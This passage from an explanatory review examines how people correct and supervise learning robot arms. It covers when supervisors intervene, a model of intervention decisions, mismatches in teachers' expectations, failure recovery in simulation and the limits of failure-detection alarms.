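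The table can't show how much each amount of training adds, because the tasks also differ between rows. Strangers made up the tasks in the first row, while Generalist chose its own, and those for GEN-1.5 were short, simple movements. But an owner who asks for something new, with no demonstration, is in the same position as the evaluators in the first row, even if they bought the robot because of a video of the tests in the last row.

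## Correcting and interrupting a learned robot

An owner whose robot often fails at new tasks will have to step in, and many robots can learn from this. When the person pushes the arm onto a better path, the software saves the correction and uses it to train the policy. The person's mental model of the robot determines when they step in, so it also affects what the policy learns. Once training changes the policy, their mental model still describes the old one.

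The software may also learn from times when the person doesn't intervene. If someone watches the arm carry a vase and does nothing, many learning methods count this as approval. But the person may have expected the arm to correct itself, or noticed the problem too late. Researchers have studied decisions about whether to intervene with people beside real robot arms, and in one case with a virtual robot on a screen.

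### Sixty people beside a robot arm

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a robot's past performance affects how people correct it. Each of the 60 participants supervised a real Kinova arm as it made 64 attempts to put a coloured shape into the hole of the same colour. They could take hold of the arm and guide it whenever they thought it needed help.

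The researchers programmed the arm to succeed in 75% of its attempts for half of the participants and 25% for the other half. In failed attempts, it headed either for a hole of the wrong colour or for a spot near the correct one. The researchers also gave the arm three kinds of path, which were short and direct, legible, or misleading. On a legible path, the arm exaggerated its movement so that people could tell early where it was going. On a misleading path, it set off towards a hole it wasn't going to use. Ten people supervised each combination.

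Participants believed that the robot was learning from their corrections and that they would earn more if it succeeded more often. In fact, its plans were fixed in advance, and everyone received the full payment. The experiment therefore shows how a robot's record affects people's corrections, but not what happens when those corrections change the robot's policy.

### When people stepped in

The researchers expected people to trust the good robot more and so wait longer before correcting it. The opposite happened.

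| Path | Time before correction: good robot | Time before correction: weak robot | Path still to travel: good robot | Path still to travel: weak robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legible | 13.6 s | 14.8 s | 16% | 4% |
| Direct | 13.5 s | 14.3 s | 14% | 5% |

With the weak robot, people usually waited until the arm had almost arrived. Wang and colleagues suggest that people held the good robot to a higher standard and gave the weak one the benefit of the doubt. They report this difference only for the legible and direct paths.

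Participants may also have waited to save effort. They corrected the weak robot about 47 times each, compared with 18 times for the good one. Letting the arm carry the shape most of the way and moving it the last few centimetres is less work than guiding it across the table every time. Waiting also does no harm if the shape can still go into the right hole. With a fragile object such as a vase, a supervisor who waits that long may be too late to prevent damage.

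The differences are also less certain than the published significance levels suggest, because the analysis treats 1,950 corrections from only 60 people as independent. The researchers acknowledge this.

### How many failures people missed

The paper also reports that people missed more of the weak robot's failures (11.3%, compared with 2.8% for the good robot) and made more unnecessary corrections to the good robot (9.8% of its successes, compared with 2.0%). These percentages don't fit the paper's counts. The weak robot made 1,920 attempts, of which 1,440 were going to fail. If people had missed 11.3% of those failures and corrected 2.0% of the 480 successes, they would have made about 1,290 corrections, but the paper lists 1,411.

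The counts do fit if the paper has swapped the labels of its measures. The 11.3% would then be the share of uncorrected attempts that were failures, not the share of failures that people missed. The table uses this reading, and its middle row is calculated from the counts.

| Measure | Weak robot | Good robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people missed | 4.1% | 7.1% |
| Successes that people corrected | about 6% | about 6% |
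| Uncorrected attempts that were failures | 11.3% | 2.8% |

People would then have missed slightly more of the good robot's failures, as the researchers had predicted. The difference nearly disappears without the first eight attempts (3.1% and 4.0%), so people may have needed a few attempts to learn how good the robot was. Only the original data could confirm this reading, but the results on timing don't depend on it.

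The last row matters most for training. People caught nearly all of the weak robot's failures, but about one in nine of the attempts they left alone was still a failure. The robot succeeded so rarely that the few failures people missed made up a noticeable share of those attempts. Software that counts every uncorrected attempt as approved would learn from those failures too.

The legibility of the path had no significant effect on how accurately people judged whether to step in. Harder pushes tended to be more precise, which fits the common assumption in learning methods that people accept less precise corrections to save effort. But the correlations were very weak (0.01 to 0.18), so the force of a push is a poor guide to how carefully someone placed the shape.

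### A formula for stepping in

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, try to get more out of people's decisions by modelling how they make them. Their formula includes the person's mental model of the robot. It assumes that people step in when their own action would be considerably better than what they expect the robot to do:

P(step in) = Φ(*Q*own − *Q*expected − *c*)

Here *Q*own is the value of the action the person would take, and *Q*expected is the average value of the actions they think the robot might take. The term *c* represents the effort of stepping in, and Φ is the same cumulative bell curve as in Soh and colleagues' model of trust. The full version also averages over the actions a person might choose.

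In this invented example, setting an object down safely is worth 3 points, breaking a vase is worth −3, and dropping a plastic jar is worth 2. Stepping in subtracts 1 point.

| Object | Person's estimate of the robot's chance | *Q*own | *Q*expected | Probability of stepping in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | 90% | 3 | 2.4 | 34% |
| Vase | 60% | 3 | 0.6 | 92% |
| Plastic jar | 60% | 3 | 2.6 | 27% |

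The table doesn't include the robot's actual chance of success. If the person believes it is 90% when it is really 60%, they will probably leave the vase to the robot.

The software trains one neural network to estimate how the person would act and another to estimate what they expect of the robot. It adjusts both until they account for when the person stepped in and what they did. After training, the first network becomes the robot's new policy and the software discards the second. Moments when the person did not step in are also informative, because they suggest that the person expected the robot's action to be about as good as their own.

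Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the method on a real robot arm that had to push an eight-sided block through a matching hole. Its initial policy couldn't do this. After four rounds of training, with three supervised attempts in each, it succeeded 80% of the time, while competing methods improved little. They then recruited ten people to supervise the arm. The formula more accurately predicted when these people would step in than did a neural network trained on earlier rounds or a rule that always predicted they wouldn't.

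The method also did well in simulation, but the simulated people followed the formula. Such a test can show whether the software learns when the formula is right, but not whether real people follow it.

In the correction experiment, Wang and colleagues' participants stepped in later with the weak robot, which gives a reason to doubt the formula. The formula implies that someone who expects less of a robot is more likely to step in at any given moment, and so should tend to step in earlier. It is based only on the current moment, a limitation that Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge, whereas people may wait because they can still fix the mistake. Software that doesn't allow for waiting could treat most of a faulty path as approved. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that, with a weak robot, learning methods give more weight to the correction than to the movement before it.

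### What three examples can teach a supervisor

Before supervising the arm, the ten participants watched three trajectories of its initial policy to learn what it could do. The software used the same trajectories to form its first estimate of the participants' mental models.

Three attempts are a very small sample. An arm that fails all three could still have a true success rate of up to 56%, by the Wilson formula used for the published success rates. Three attempts can also easily miss a particular fault. If the arm twists the block the wrong way in one attempt out of five, there is a 51% chance (0.8³) that someone watching three attempts won't see it happen, and they may then recognise the fault too late when it does occur.

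People may also learn less from the examples than the software assumes. Even after 13 examples of HERB's less natural motion, many participants still expected the wrong movement. The software starts by imitating the three trajectories, while a person combines them with expectations about how arms move, so the two can start with different predictions.

Three examples were more useful in the block task than they would be in a kitchen. The arm always started with the same block in its gripper and had to reach the same box, so the examples covered much of what participants would see. In one part of the study, participants also watched the retrained policy after each of five rounds, so they could update their mental models. An owner whose robot retrains overnight would need a similar demonstration in the morning. Clips of critical states, which prepared people to take control of a simulated car,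 might work better than three ordinary attempts.

Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their method assumes people have an accurate mental model of the policy, and that the effect of inaccurate models still needs research. They asked participants to rate the policies, but a short prediction test before each round would have shown how inaccurate the participants' mental models were.

### What teachers think the robot is learning

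Someone who corrects a robot also has beliefs about what it will learn from the correction. If the robot is carrying a vase and they pull its arm away from the edge of the table, they may mean "keep the vase away from edges", but the robot may learn only to go further left.

In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025) tried to measure this gap by having 150 people teach a virtual robot a puzzle similar to sudoku, with coloured shapes in place of numbers. In each of up to 25 rounds, participants showed the robot three pieces and wrote down in at most ten words what they wanted it to learn. The robot didn't receive the words and learned only from what the pieces had in common or how they differed. For example, three blue pieces taught it the colour blue.

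A language model matched the participant's words to the list of concepts the robot could learn. The software then calculated a mismatch score:

mismatch = 1 − (concepts learned that the person intended) / (all concepts learned)

If the robot learned nothing, the score was 1. The formula counts lessons the person didn't intend, but it misses intended lessons the robot failed to learn if it learned another intended one. In one of the paper's examples, a participant wants to teach both shapes and colours, but the robot learns only colours. The paper gives a mismatch of 0.5, while the formula gives 1 − 1/1 = 0, a perfect match.

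One group of 50 received feedback based on the mismatch score after each round. A second group learned only whether the robot had picked up anything, and a third received neither kind of feedback. Their average teaching scores were 10.5, 9.5 and 8.9 out of 13. The first group did clearly better than the third, but its advantage over the second only just reached significance in a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give a *p*-value of about 0.10.

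Participants who received the mismatch feedback did not feel they understood the robot better. They rated their mental model of how it learned at 2.06 out of 5, compared with 2.24 and 2.28 in the other groups. The teaching experiments with grid worlds showed that such ratings are a poor test of understanding. But the better teaching scores don't prove that mental models improved either, because people can drop a method that gets bad feedback without knowing why it failed.

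The score also requires a list of what the robot has just learned, which a learned policy can't provide. After someone pushes the arm, a developer would have to test the robot in other situations to find out what it learned from the push.

People may even be wrong about whether the robot is learning at all. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) proposes a scale for how closely a robot's learning follows the teaching. The scale runs from a robot that never changes, through one that updates once after the whole session and one that updates several times during it, to one that learns continuously. The researchers placed 20 earlier studies on the scale twice, once for how the robot actually learned and once for how its learning appeared to the teacher.

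Studies of people teaching robots suggest that teachers judge the robot mainly by what they can see. In some of the studies, the robot never learned, but its gaze and scripted reactions made it seem attentive, and people exaggerated their demonstrations or changed their timing to help it. In another, people who saw their robot move to a new position between demonstrations thought it more important to vary their demonstrations than people whose robot stayed still did, although neither robot learned until afterwards.

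The review had no new participants and drew its 20 studies from one paper's reference list. Dallas and colleagues inferred the teacher's view from how each robot presented its learning, without asking teachers. Their scale is still useful for describing the risk in a home. An owner who corrects a robot arm at noon and sees the same mistake at one o'clock may conclude that correcting it is pointless, when the robot updates at night. Another owner may see one good attempt straight after a correction and stop watching, although the robot has not yet learned from the correction.

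### Carrying on with an empty gripper

Knowing when to step in is harder if the robot fails in ways the supervisor doesn't expect. When people reach for a bowl and miss, they notice immediately and try again. *LIBERO-Recover* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot that missed a black bowl and then moved its empty gripper towards the plate where the bowl belonged. Another robot, told to open a drawer, made a placing movement near a plate instead.

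A supervisor who watches only the path of the arm might think that all is well, because moving towards the plate is right for a robot that is holding a bowl. The supervisor has to look at the gripper to see whether the robot is holding it. They may also wait because they assume that the robot will soon notice its mistake, as a person would.

The researchers collected failures like these from six policies and used 2,178 of the resulting situations to test whether a policy could recover and finish the task. A policy called OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 97% of the time on the ordinary versions of the tasks, but about 23% of the time when starting from the failures, on average over the four sets of tasks (the paper's text gives 20.8%). The next table shows its recovery rates by type of failure, as simple averages over the same four sets.

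| Situation after the failure | What the robot has to do | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing important has changed | Try again | 48% |
| The object has shifted but is still usable | Adapt its grasp | 26% |
| The object is no longer usable as it is | Put it right first | 14% |
| Something else is in the way | Clear the obstacle first | 5% |

Some of the failures show why recovery was so difficult, even for policies trained on examples of it. After a carton of orange juice fell over, one policy kept reaching for it as though it were still upright. Another policy reached for a wine bottle with a bowl in the way and pushed into the bowl, which made the scene harder to put right.

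Waiting therefore has a drawback here that it didn't have with the coloured shapes. In one example, the researchers restarted a task from successive points in a failed run. The policy could still finish from the points before the failure, but not from any point after it. If supervisors give a weak robot the benefit of the doubt, as Wang and colleagues' participants seemed to, they may wait for a recovery that is unlikely to happen.

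Training on human demonstrations of recovery helped only a little. OpenVLA-OFT's average recovery rate rose to 25.4%, while its success on the ordinary tasks hardly changed. Recovery also worked better when the policies used new camera images more often. These policies plan several movements at a time and carry them out before using a new image. At 20 movements per second, a robot that carries out 32 movements before using a new image acts on an old one for 1.6 seconds, and it can knock over an object in that time.

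All of these failures happened in simulation, and Liu and colleagues did not compare the policies with people. The recovery rates are low partly because every situation in the test came from a run that had gone wrong. These rates measure how well policies cope after a failure and can't be used to estimate how often they fail.

### Alarms for the supervisor

Software that detects failures could tell supervisors when to look. *SAFE* (2025) describes a detector for vision-language-action models that uses the model's internal numbers from just before the model turns them into movements. When the researchers plotted these numbers, the ones from failing attempts lay close together, even across different tasks. They therefore trained a small neural network to turn the numbers into a failure score, using both successful and failed attempts. An alarm goes off when the score passes a limit, which they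 set using successful attempts.

The researchers measured accuracy by how often a randomly chosen failed attempt received a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing would give 50%. The table shows averages for simulated robots, on tasks the detector had trained on and on tasks it had not.

| What the detector uses | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The model's internal numbers, with a trained network (*SAFE*) | 81–82% | 77–78% |
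| The same numbers, by similarity to stored attempts | 81% | 74% |
| How much ten proposed movements differ | 71% | 71% |
| The probability the model gives its own choices | 56% | 62% |

The last row covers only two of the four combinations of model and tasks in the test. Its result fits what Zollo and Zemel found about such probabilities. *SAFE* did better than the alternatives on average, and one version had the highest accuracy with a real Franka arm. The unseen tasks used the same robots and similar surroundings, so the results don't show how well the detector would work with a different robot.

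A detector that scores 78% is less useful as an alarm than the score suggests. Suppose that the scores of failed and successful attempts form two bell curves of equal width, and that the owner accepts a false alarm in 10% of successful attempts. The detector would then catch about 42% of failures. If the robot failed in 20 of 100 attempts, the detector would give about eight correct alarms and eight false ones, and miss about twelve failures. A lower limit would catch more failures but cause more false alarms. The rate of false alarms is also hard to guarantee on new tasks, because the researchers set the limit using familiar ones.

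The timing of the alarm also matters. In some simulated examples, it went off when a robot had missed its grasp and carried on to the placing movement, the same mistake as with the black bowl. A supervisor could still step in because the object was on the table. In two examples with the real arm, it went off after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped out of the gripper, and an alarm after a slip is too late if the object is a vase.

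The main experiments in *SAFE* score the robots' attempts and don't include a supervisor who responds to the alarm, so they can't show whether people would step in sooner, ignore an alarm that is wrong half the time, or stop watching because they think the detector will warn them. People may also keep relying on an alarm after it has missed a failure, as people in the evacuation experiment followed a robot that had got lost.

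A useful test would have people supervise the same robot with and without the alarm, and count both the failures they catch in time and those they miss while the alarm is silent. If supervisors step in only when the alarm sounds, nobody will correct the failures it misses, and a learning method that counts uncorrected attempts as approved will train the robot to repeat them.
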